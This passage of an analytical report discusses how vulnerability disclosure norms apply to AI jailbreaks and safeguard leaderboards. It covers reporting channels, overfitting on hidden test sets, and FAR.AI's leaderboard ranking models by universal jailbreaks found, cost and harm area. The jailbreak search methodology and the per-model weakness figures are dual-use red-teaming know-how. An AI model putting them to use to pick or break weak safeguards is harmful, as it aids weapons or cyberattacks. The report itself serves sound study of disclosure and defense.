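| Simple comparison, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Simple comparison, recalculated | about +0.27 | about +0.02 |
| Regression | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The recalculated effect of publishing depends almost entirely on one very uncertain average from the first period, so it could easily be zero. In the regression, attacks were also more frequent after publication, and more frequent still after a patch. A third method, which allowed the attack rate to change over time, predicted that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks a day. That figure can't be taken literally, because published flaws without a patch averaged only 0.45 attacks a day.

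The methods disagree partly because there were so few attacks to study, as only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organization. They count all attempts, even those that would have failed on a real computer, and after a patch attackers may try more often but do less damage.

The study also found that when a flaw became public together with its patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues think attackers learned from the patches. The two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways, but the explanation is plausible because a patch shows exactly which part of a program changed.

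*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), a later study, compared flaws disclosed publicly in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. It found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems after full disclosure. According to a course summary from Temple University, the attacks came earlier but their total volume didn't change.

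Earlier attacks can still do more harm. Suppose 80% of computers are unpatched in the first week and 20% after three months. If criminals attack 1,000 computers at random, they will hit about 800 unpatched ones in the first week but about 200 after three months, so the earlier attacks could claim four times as many victims.

Together, these studies make it likely that publishing the details of a flaw leads to earlier attacks, but they don't establish the net effect on harm. They all concern specific software flaws, and none measures the effect of publishing only that one product is weaker than another.

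### Does publicity speed up repairs?

If disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner, that could offset some of the extra attacks. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If a vendor with no public pressure had a steady 1% chance of releasing its patch each day, customers would wait 100 days on average. Disclosure would raise that daily chance to nearly 2.5% and cut the average wait to about 40 days.

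The comparison is difficult because people don't choose at random which flaws to disclose. They may publish the most serious ones, which the vendor would have fixed quickly anyway, or ones the vendor has already ignored. A post on the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data from the same research and argued that the curves contradicted the popular belief that public disclosure speeds up patches. The study tried to adjust for differences between the flaws and a plot of this kind doesn't, so the disagreement shows how much the conclusion depends on those adjustments.

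There is also some evidence that disclosure gives software companies a financial motive to make their products more secure. The honeypot study cites work by Telang and Wattal, who found that these companies lost market value when someone disclosed a flaw in their products. Rescorla was right that the evidence was thin in 2004, but it has since moved somewhat in favor of disclosure.

Anderson's experience supports the same conclusion. Security vendors he dealt with preferred to keep quiet about bugs and released patches only when forced to, for example by television coverage. Secrecy can also fail to keep flaws hidden. In February 2003 Citibank obtained a court order banning reports of flaws in cash machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed at a trial. The three had published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000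 times.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

Researchers who lost patience with vendors turned to full disclosure, immediately publishing everything they knew, often on public mailing lists and sometimes with working attack code. Vendors then had to respond, and users who knew how could protect themselves. But many others could do little to prevent an attack until a patch arrived.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker first and the public after an agreed time for repair. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled such reports since 1988. It passes each report to every affected maker, helps them coordinate their repairs, and by default publishes an advisory after 45 days, whether or not there is a patch. Without a deadline, a maker might suppress a finding forever, as Anderson's nine-month case shows.

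Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a patch before it publishes the details of a flaw. Since 2021, if the patch comes out in that time, the team has usually waited 30 days after its release before publishing, so that users can install it. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details.

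Project Zero wanted its announcement to help companies that build other makers' software into their own products, since those companies also have to pass the patch on to their customers. But attackers also learn from the announcement that a certain product has a flaw worth looking for. They get a similar hint from a ranking about the product in last place. Project Zero judged the hint worth giving because finding the flaw would still take a lot of work.

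AI tools strain this system by making reports easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the team behind the widely used data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. Reports of real flaws cause a different problem, because finding flaws faster doesn't make them easier to fix. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and AI raises the number it receives from 15 to 60. After three months it has a backlog of 120 flaws, which would take six months to fix, so many 90-day deadlines will pass before it can release a patch.

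AI tools also weaken Rescorla's case for silence. If researchers and criminals run similar models on the same code, they will probably find some of the same flaws, which raises p and makes a long embargo riskier. Anderson's theorem suggests that making flaws easier to find need not favor either side, but attackers gain if makers can't repair flaws as fast as people find them.

### Are AI weaknesses like software flaws?

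In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared misuse. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for immediate publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that neither side could assume that the comparison between AI and computer security held.

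Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone," skilled enough to apply a published result but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask the same questions about defenders, and whether an effective fix exists and can reach the people who need it.

Software flaws usually score well on these tests. A maker can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, and someone else would probably have found the flaw anyway. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

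Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often resembles the lock. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit that no company can patch. Detectors can help, but attackers can train against them. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to detect afterward unless they retrained the detector on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant share of cases.

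Their argument is about research that gives people a new ability, such as imitating a voice. A jailbreak instead defeats a safeguard that a particular company can change. If the model runs on the company's own computers, a repair reaches every user at once, and the software comparison works fairly well. If people have downloaded the model, the company can't recall their copies, and the comparison with locks is closer.

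It isn't clear that a quick repair lasts, even for an online model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google doesn't think disclosure programs are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts." Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

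Both claims can be true. A developer can often stop a particular jailbreak quickly, but the studies of language-model defenses found that attackers who adapted could get past many defenses that had stopped known attacks. If a repair blocks only the reported wording, publishing the jailbreak's general method is still dangerous after the repair. That is a reason to disclose fewer details or to test the repair against new variations first, but not a good reason to refuse reports, since developers working on a long-term solution also need to know which attacks succeed.

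### Few places to report a jailbreak

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Policies accepted reports of model extraction (copying a model) 90% of the time, prompt injection 71% of the time and jailbreaks 27% of the time. Companies that develop the models did better than the rest, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel.

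When Barton-Cooper and Gleave looked at the leading developers in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both paid for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher had to be accepted into the program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. It was also unclear whether someone who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could warn the other companies.

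Researchers could not get a substantive response from some other companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful requests. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. Google users could mark an answer as unsafe, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to describe the method that produced the answer or learn how Google responded.

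Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone sue it. Developers also have a reputation to protect, and they decide for themselves how serious each jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish.

Anthropic has shown that it can run a more open program. After the US government cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks, the company set up a channel for reporting such jailbreaks. Anyone can use it without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why this program differs so much from the one for weapons. Another reason may be that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer fixes its model,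 whereas a software patch can make a particular cyberattack useless.

They want all developers to open year-round reporting channels, publish their criteria for judging severity, and limit secrecy agreements to the harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the weakness or a set period has passed. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks and how long repairs take.

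CERT/CC is the model for this. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far methods from computer security can reduce the risks of generative AI.

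Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so his organization could benefit from more outside testing. Barton-Cooper has had his own reports ignored. Their main complaint is easy to check, though, because anyone can see whether a company publishes a reporting channel. It is harder to know whether a clearinghouse could keep its reports safe, since it would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place.

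### A ranking is not a flaw report

These rules fit a leaderboard only partly, because a ranking and a flaw report contain different information.

| | Flaw report | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Usually one flaw, sometimes in several products | Many defenses at once |
| What the maker can repair | The reported flaw | Often nothing specific, unless the organizer shares the attacks |
| Use to attackers after a repair | Falls as users install the patch | May continue, because some product is always the weakest |
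| Delay before publication | Often 45 or 90 days | None by default |

A ranking without attack details gives attackers much less than a flaw report does. They still have to find a way in, and if they already have one, they could try it on every product themselves. The ranking matters most to people who can use a known attack but lack the time, skill or access to compare the products. Criminals with a multi-scanner can mostly make that comparison already, but someone who has collected a few jailbreaks and risks losing an account with every failed attempt may not be able to.

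A ranking also gives the maker of a weak product less information for fixing it, unless the organizer privately sends the maker the successful attacks. AV-Test did this with malware samples, and FAR.AI did it with the full version of its report.

Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the argument that researchers needn't be careful because someone else will soon publish the same information, since if everyone reasons that way, everyone publishes. Leaderboard organizers might make the same argument, but by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning they should ask what would happen if every organizer published at the same level of detail. Attackers could combine one leaderboard's ranking with another's list of successful attacks, even if neither was much use alone.

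An embargo is also harder to arrange for a ranking than for a flaw. Suppose a product stops 60 of 100 attacks, and the organizer sends its maker the other 40 and waits 90 days. If the organizer then publishes the original score, buyers may avoid a product that has since improved. If the organizer repeats the same test, the product will score 100% even if its maker only blocked those 40 attacks one by one. To find out whether the repairs protect against anything else, the organizer has to test the product again with attacks the maker hasn't seen.

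## How far a hidden test set protects a ranking

A hidden test set consists of attacks or other test items that organizers keep from entrants to prevent overfitting. But even if no outsider sees the items, the published scores can still be too high or reveal information about them.

### The winner is partly lucky

Suppose that 100 defenses are equally good and each would block 80% of all attacks of some kind. An organizer tests each one once, on 1,000 hidden attacks. Chance alone makes the scores vary, with a standard error of:

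√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points

Suppose 100 defenses each block 80% of attacks, and a leaderboard tests them on 1,000 hidden attacks. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best of 100 independent scores is usually about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the winner will score about 83%, even if nobody has cheated or learned anything about the test. On new attacks of the same kind, it would still block about 80%. Using 10,000 attacks would shrink the standard error to 0.4 points and the winning score to about 81%.

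*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives a more extreme example. A program that guesses 20 coin flips has only a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 programs guess independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one will get 18 or more right, and its maker will seem to have found a way to predict coin flips.

Real entrants often use similar methods and make the same mistakes, so their scores vary together and the winner's score is less inflated. An organizer can also test the winner on a second hidden set and publish that score instead.

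### How scores leak the answers

Repeated submissions are a bigger problem because they can reveal the hidden answers. In many machine-learning contests, entrants receive the test items without the right answers. An entrant who changes one answer and sees the score rise has learned that the new answer is right. Changing many answers at once reveals less about each, but the information adds up over many submissions.

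Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, simulated an entrant who knew nothing about the task and combined random guesses that had scored well. The contest had 12,000 yes-or-no answers, and 4,000 of them determined the public score. That score became strongly inflated, but the entrant did no better than a coin flip on the other 8,000 answers.

*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Suresh, 2019) reports that when each item has two possible answers, k submissions scored on n items can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions double the inflation. By a rough calculation, Blum and Hardt's guesser would appear 57% accurate after 400 submissions and 64% accurate after 1,600.

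Organizers of real contests worry about this too. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes a contest in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. The same 100 hidden puzzles had produced about 10,000 scores over four competitions. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that entrants could work out features of the hidden puzzles by changing their programs and watching their scores. The organizers now use one set of 120 puzzles for scores during the contest and another 120 for the final result.

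### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed giving entrants less feedback. Their method, the Ladder, has three steps:

1. Score each new submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the entrant's last reported best by more than a set margin, report the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and an entrant's best score is 80%. If the next submission scores 80.6%, the entrant sees 80% again. If it scores 81.3%, the entrant sees 81%. The entrant can no longer use small changes in the score, which are often due to chance, to guide later submissions. The reported score can also rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes.

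The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the reported best stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, whatever strategy the entrant uses. The possible error grows much more slowly than with ordinary scoring:

ordinary scoring: error can grow in proportion to √(k/n)

the Ladder: error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3)

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by about 1.26. The restriction may do little harm to honest entrants. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real contest, the ranking hardly changed.

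The guarantee assumes that the hidden items are drawn independently and at random from the same source as the data the entrants' programs will face later. The simplest version also assumes each entrant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant has. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission, whoever sent it, with the scores already in the table.

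The Ladder also tracks only one score, while a security ranking may give a separate result for each class of attack. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that tracking several scores can greatly weaken the protection. A submission can then set a new record under one weighting of the scores without doing so under another, so entrants get useful feedback more often. The number of test items needed grows only with log k if the number of scores is fixed, but with √k if the number of scores grows in proportion to log k.

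Allouah and Duchi then simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks with five to ten scores each. The attacker saw a submission's scores only if no earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. In 95% of trials, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused test but not on fresh data. When the attacker saw only new records in a single overall score, this happened about 49% of the time. The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

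### What happened on ordinary leaderboards

Reusing a test set has done less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been competing on the old test sets for almost ten years and had often tuned their classifiers directly on them.

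Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = tuning to the old test + change in the data + chance

The better classifiers generally lost less accuracy, and the order hardly changed. The leader on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% but still came third on the new one. This suggests that tuning didn't cause most of the drop. If it had, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their makers had seen the most earlier results.

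Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores on their new ImageNet test mainly to slightly harder pictures. When they instead chose the pictures whose labels people had agreed on most often, average accuracy was about 14 points higher than on their main new test. They can't rule out that tuning had inflated every classifier's score on the original test by about the same amount, but that would not have changed the ranking.

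*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Kaggle scores entries on one part of the hidden answers during a contest and on another part at the end. It usually splits the answers at random, so a change in the data can't explain a difference between the two scores.

Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting, even in a contest with about 35,000 submissions. When the best entries showed signs of it, the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy. The largest gaps between public and hidden test scores came from contests with very small test sets, one with only 90 public test items, or with splits that weren't random. They suggest using at least 10,000 test items.

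One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder on themselves. Other explanations are the similarity of competing classifiers (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019)) and the large number of possible labels (*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019)).

### Choosing which score to publish

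Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by asking visitors to compare two anonymous answers to their own questions. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers can't simply memorize the test. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

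Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from chance, like the winner among the 100 equal defenses.

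The two sides disagree about how much testing several versions helps. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that the amount of variation in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in. Both sides had something at stake, since LMArena ran the site and several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models competed on it.

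As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allowed private tests of several versions. If a developer has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This is like retesting a winner whose first score may have been lucky. Hiding the test items wouldn't have stopped developers from picking the best of several scores, because they can do that without knowing the test.

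### Why security may be different

The reassuring results come from fields where nobody changes the data to make a classifier fail. Photographs of dogs don't become harder to recognize as classifiers improve, but attackers change their methods when a defense starts to work. The middle term in Recht and colleagues' equation, the change in the data, can therefore become very large. The Ladder's guarantee doesn't cover this because it assumes that future data will come from the same source as the test data.

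Security tests also lack some of the conditions that may have limited overfitting elsewhere. Many have only two outcomes, blocked or not blocked, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels. Some are small. The antivirus tests that ran live malware in 2008 used dozens of samples, far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

Even keeping the test hidden can be hard. To test an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, an organizer has to send the test items there. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this creates some risk that the puzzles used during the contest will leak. Testing an online model's safeguards carries the same risk, and the model's developer may already be looking through incoming prompts for new attacks.

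### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

A contest to detect deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's, falls between ordinary machine learning and security. The organizers deliberately made some test videos harder to classify, but nobody revised the videos to beat a particular detector.

Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models. The organizers scored the models on 4,000 video clips for a public leaderboard, then chose the winners using 10,000 other clips. During the contest, they kept both sets hidden and published only the scores on the first.

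The best model on the public leaderboard was 82.56% accurate. The best model on the final clips was only 65.18% accurate, and it had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The next four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

The two sets contained different kinds of video, which may explain some of what looks like severe overfitting. All the public leaderboard's clips came from footage the organizers commissioned for the challenge, while half of the final clips came from the internet. The final set also included new alterations, such as a filter that puts a dog mask on a face.

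*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) gives the winners' results for each half of the final set. The table uses the contest's official measure, log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake scores about 0.69.

| Winner | Public rank | Final rank | Log loss on new challenge clips | Log loss on internet videos |
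|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 1 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 37 | 2 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 3 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 4 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 5 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

All five did well on the new challenge clips, which showed people who had not appeared in any earlier set. This suggests that they had not badly overfitted to the public leaderboard's clips. Their poor results came almost entirely from the internet videos, so the change in the type of data hurt these models far more than overfitting did.

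The order also changed. Of the five, NTechLab did best on the challenge clips and worst on the internet videos. A hidden test made only of challenge clips would have put it ahead of the other four, which would have been a poor guide for anyone checking videos found online.

Some of what the detectors had learned still applied to internet videos. Given one fake and one genuine video, the best detector would rate the fake as more suspicious about 73% of the time.

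Overfitting may still explain some of the changes in rank. Dolhansky and colleagues don't give separate results for the models that led the public leaderboard but missed the top five, and those are the most likely to have overfitted. Chance probably played a part too, because the top two final scores differed by only 0.0004.

A later contest limited feedback much more strictly. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organizers released the public test set only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the top entries on another set that no entrant had seen, and the ranking changed little. This is good evidence that the entrants hadn't tuned to the public test, but it doesn't show how their detectors would do against someone trying to fool them.

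### What hiding cannot protect

A score on a hidden test set gives a fair estimate of how well a defense stops attacks like those in the test, provided the organizer also limits feedback and doesn't let makers choose which results to publish. But hiding the test doesn't strengthen the defense, and an attacker who can try new attacks on the defense doesn't need to know which ones the test contains.

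After the 2020 challenge, researchers at three universities tried to fool the winning detectors. Meta reports that they presented ways to make the detectors flag genuine videos and miss fake ones. They needed access to the detectors, but not to the hidden clips.

Attackers can learn from a defense's responses much as contest entrants learn from their scores. The contest organizer can limit entrants to one submission, but only the defense's operator can limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

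Secrecy isn't always necessary for a reliable score. RobustBench publishes its attacks, and most of its scores have held up. MLCommons hides the prompts in its jailbreak benchmark, but anyone with access to the tested models can still try other prompts.

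## What current rankings of AI safeguards publish and withhold

The industry consortium MLCommons, the security company Gray Swan, and FAR.AI publish comparisons of AI safeguards while keeping most of their attacks secret. This secrecy makes overfitting harder, but each organization must still decide how much to disclose about which models fail and at what.

### How FAR.AI tests a safeguard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026, with one flagship model each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Timm and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could get these models to help with attacks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 per area. Half are openly malicious. The other half ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed them.

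To the 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques, the team added 500 that one experienced tester chose. All 1,500 attacks are fixed.

Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. The team used a three-stage screen instead, applied separately to each model and area:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if at least four worked.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that worked at least half the time.
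3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

The first-stage screen rejects few effective attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has only about a 3% chance of failing it.

The label "universal" is loose, since a jailbreak has to reach 75% in only one of the five areas. The counts are still probably too low, because computer programs graded the answers and missed some successes. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the programs had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The programs also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so a success means that a safeguard failed, but not necessarily that the attacker got instructions that work.

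### The results of July 2026

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Random search greatly understates what a skilled attacker could do against the two weaker models. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

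Random attacks still ranked the models in the same order as expert attacks and found the same weak spots. Across the two models and five areas, the success rates of the two kinds of attack rose and fell together closely (a rank correlation of 0.93). An organizer may not need an expert to find a weak model's weak spots, though two models are a small sample.

FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every area. Neither the random nor the expert search found a universal jailbreak for that model in biology. The random search found none in biology for any of the four models, so someone worried only about biological weapons would see no difference between them in the random search results.

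FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but it doesn't seem to have announced a new edition by early December 2026. OpenAI and Google had both released newer models by then, so the July results are a poor guide to the latest ones.

### What a $58 jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent using each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. These averages imply total spending of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

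A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on one idea are worth little more than the idea itself. Timm and colleagues therefore also modeled an attacker who tries one combination at a time. This attacker tests it on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and otherwise tests it on about 100 before relying on it:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

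The estimate rises if the successful combinations are near-duplicates, because a model with one weakness is harder to break than one with ten separate weaknesses. Outside biology, the expected cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. An attacker who skipped the quick test on eight requests would pay far more, up to $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

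The assumptions can therefore change the price about tenfold, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried. The order of the areas is less stable. In the launch statement, a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $24 on average, the lowest of any area. In the single-attacker model, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas where Grok 4.5 failed, at $206. That model gives less credit to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that barely pass, and either could explain the reversal.

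The $14,000 figure is a minimum. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random draw of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time. Finding none in such a draw is therefore good evidence that fewer than three in 1,000 work, and $14,000 is roughly what an attacker would have to spend at that rate. Timm and colleagues use the same minimum wherever they found nothing, so readers can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

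All these estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include model usage fees but not the attacker's time or the risk of losing an account. Timm and colleagues say the figures are useful for comparing models but are not what an attacker without the toolkit would actually pay.

### Why the test leaves out adaptive attacks

Timm and colleagues excluded any method that repeatedly queries a model and revises the attack. They acknowledge that such methods can work especially well against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. But each method needs its own search against the live model, which was feasible only for a handful of prompts, not for all their attacks and requests.

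That is a good reason not to make all 1,500 attacks adaptive, but it doesn't rule out a smaller test that gives one automated attacker the same budget against each model. Such a test might have separated the two leaders, which the fixed attacks couldn't do.

The omission matters most for the highest-ranked models, as it did for research defenses that stopped fixed attacks but failed against adaptive ones. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that every frontier model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, although the time needed to break some of them had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies works for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests these models for the government. The talk may not cover the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, but it gives reason to doubt that they are unbreakable.

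FAR.AI doesn't claim that they are. It published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model must not reliably help with attacks in the five areas when someone uses a known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks. FAR.AI based the standard on defenses that other developers have described publicly and already use, such as filters on prompts and answers and monitors that read a model's reasoning. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

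### Who learned what from FAR.AI

| Information | Who received it |
|---|---|
| Order of the models, number of jailbreaks and costs by area | Everyone |
| Test method and general kinds of technique | Everyone |
| Shortened examples of harmful answers | Everyone |
| Full examples | The developers of the models that gave them |
| Unredacted report | Frontier developers before publication; on request, governments, AI safety institutes and established security researchers |

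FAR.AI also says it withheld some attacks. In a public chart of how much each technique helped, Timm and colleagues replaced the names with numbers, so readers can see that a few techniques accounted for much of the gain but not which ones.

The developers had little time to act on the unredacted report. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13 and published on July 29, so SpaceXAI had at most 16 days to respond. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, which gave Google at most 30 days. Both periods are shorter than the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows before disclosing a software flaw.

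### Pressure on developers, guidance for attackers

FAR.AI argues that the safety of all frontier models depends greatly on the weakest one an attacker can reach. If so, naming that model brings the greatest benefit if its developer repairs it, and the greatest harm if attackers exploit it first. Publishing results by area adds to the harm, because an attacker can look up which model to try for a particular purpose.

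The ranking FAR.AI published may matter more than the details it withheld. According to the launch statement, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes. A widely shared prompt can stop working as soon as a developer blocks it, but knowing which model is weakest stays useful to attackers until that model's safeguards improve overall.

It is uncertain how long that takes. The launch statement says all the weaknesses are fixable without a scientific breakthrough. But Timm and colleagues also say the strongest safeguards appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company that copies published methods should be faster than the companies that developed them, but attackers could still have months to use the ranking.

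Private warnings might have avoided this, but companies don't always respond to them, and a public last-place ranking is harder to ignore. When a researcher reported a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, the company sent only an automated reply.

There is no good evidence yet that the leaderboard made any developer improve. Grok 4.5 was better than Grok 4.3 in biology, where the expert found no universal jailbreaks, down from ten. In the other four areas, it was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. FAR.AI tested both versions before it published anything, so the leaderboard can't have caused either change.

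A second edition could provide better evidence if FAR.AI tested the next models from Google and SpaceXAI on a new random draw as well as the old combinations, since developers could have used the unredacted report to patch the old ones. Even if the new models did better, their developers might have planned the improvement before the ranking appeared.

There is also no known case of an attacker using the leaderboard to choose a model. Timm and colleagues cite reports that lone attackers, a terrorist group and governments had already misused AI models, but all of these came before the leaderboard, which shows that such attackers can find usable models without it. A developer who sees a jailbreak attempt usually can't tell why the attacker picked that model, so a few cases of attackers using the leaderboard could easily go unnoticed.

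### MLCommons hides more and tests different models

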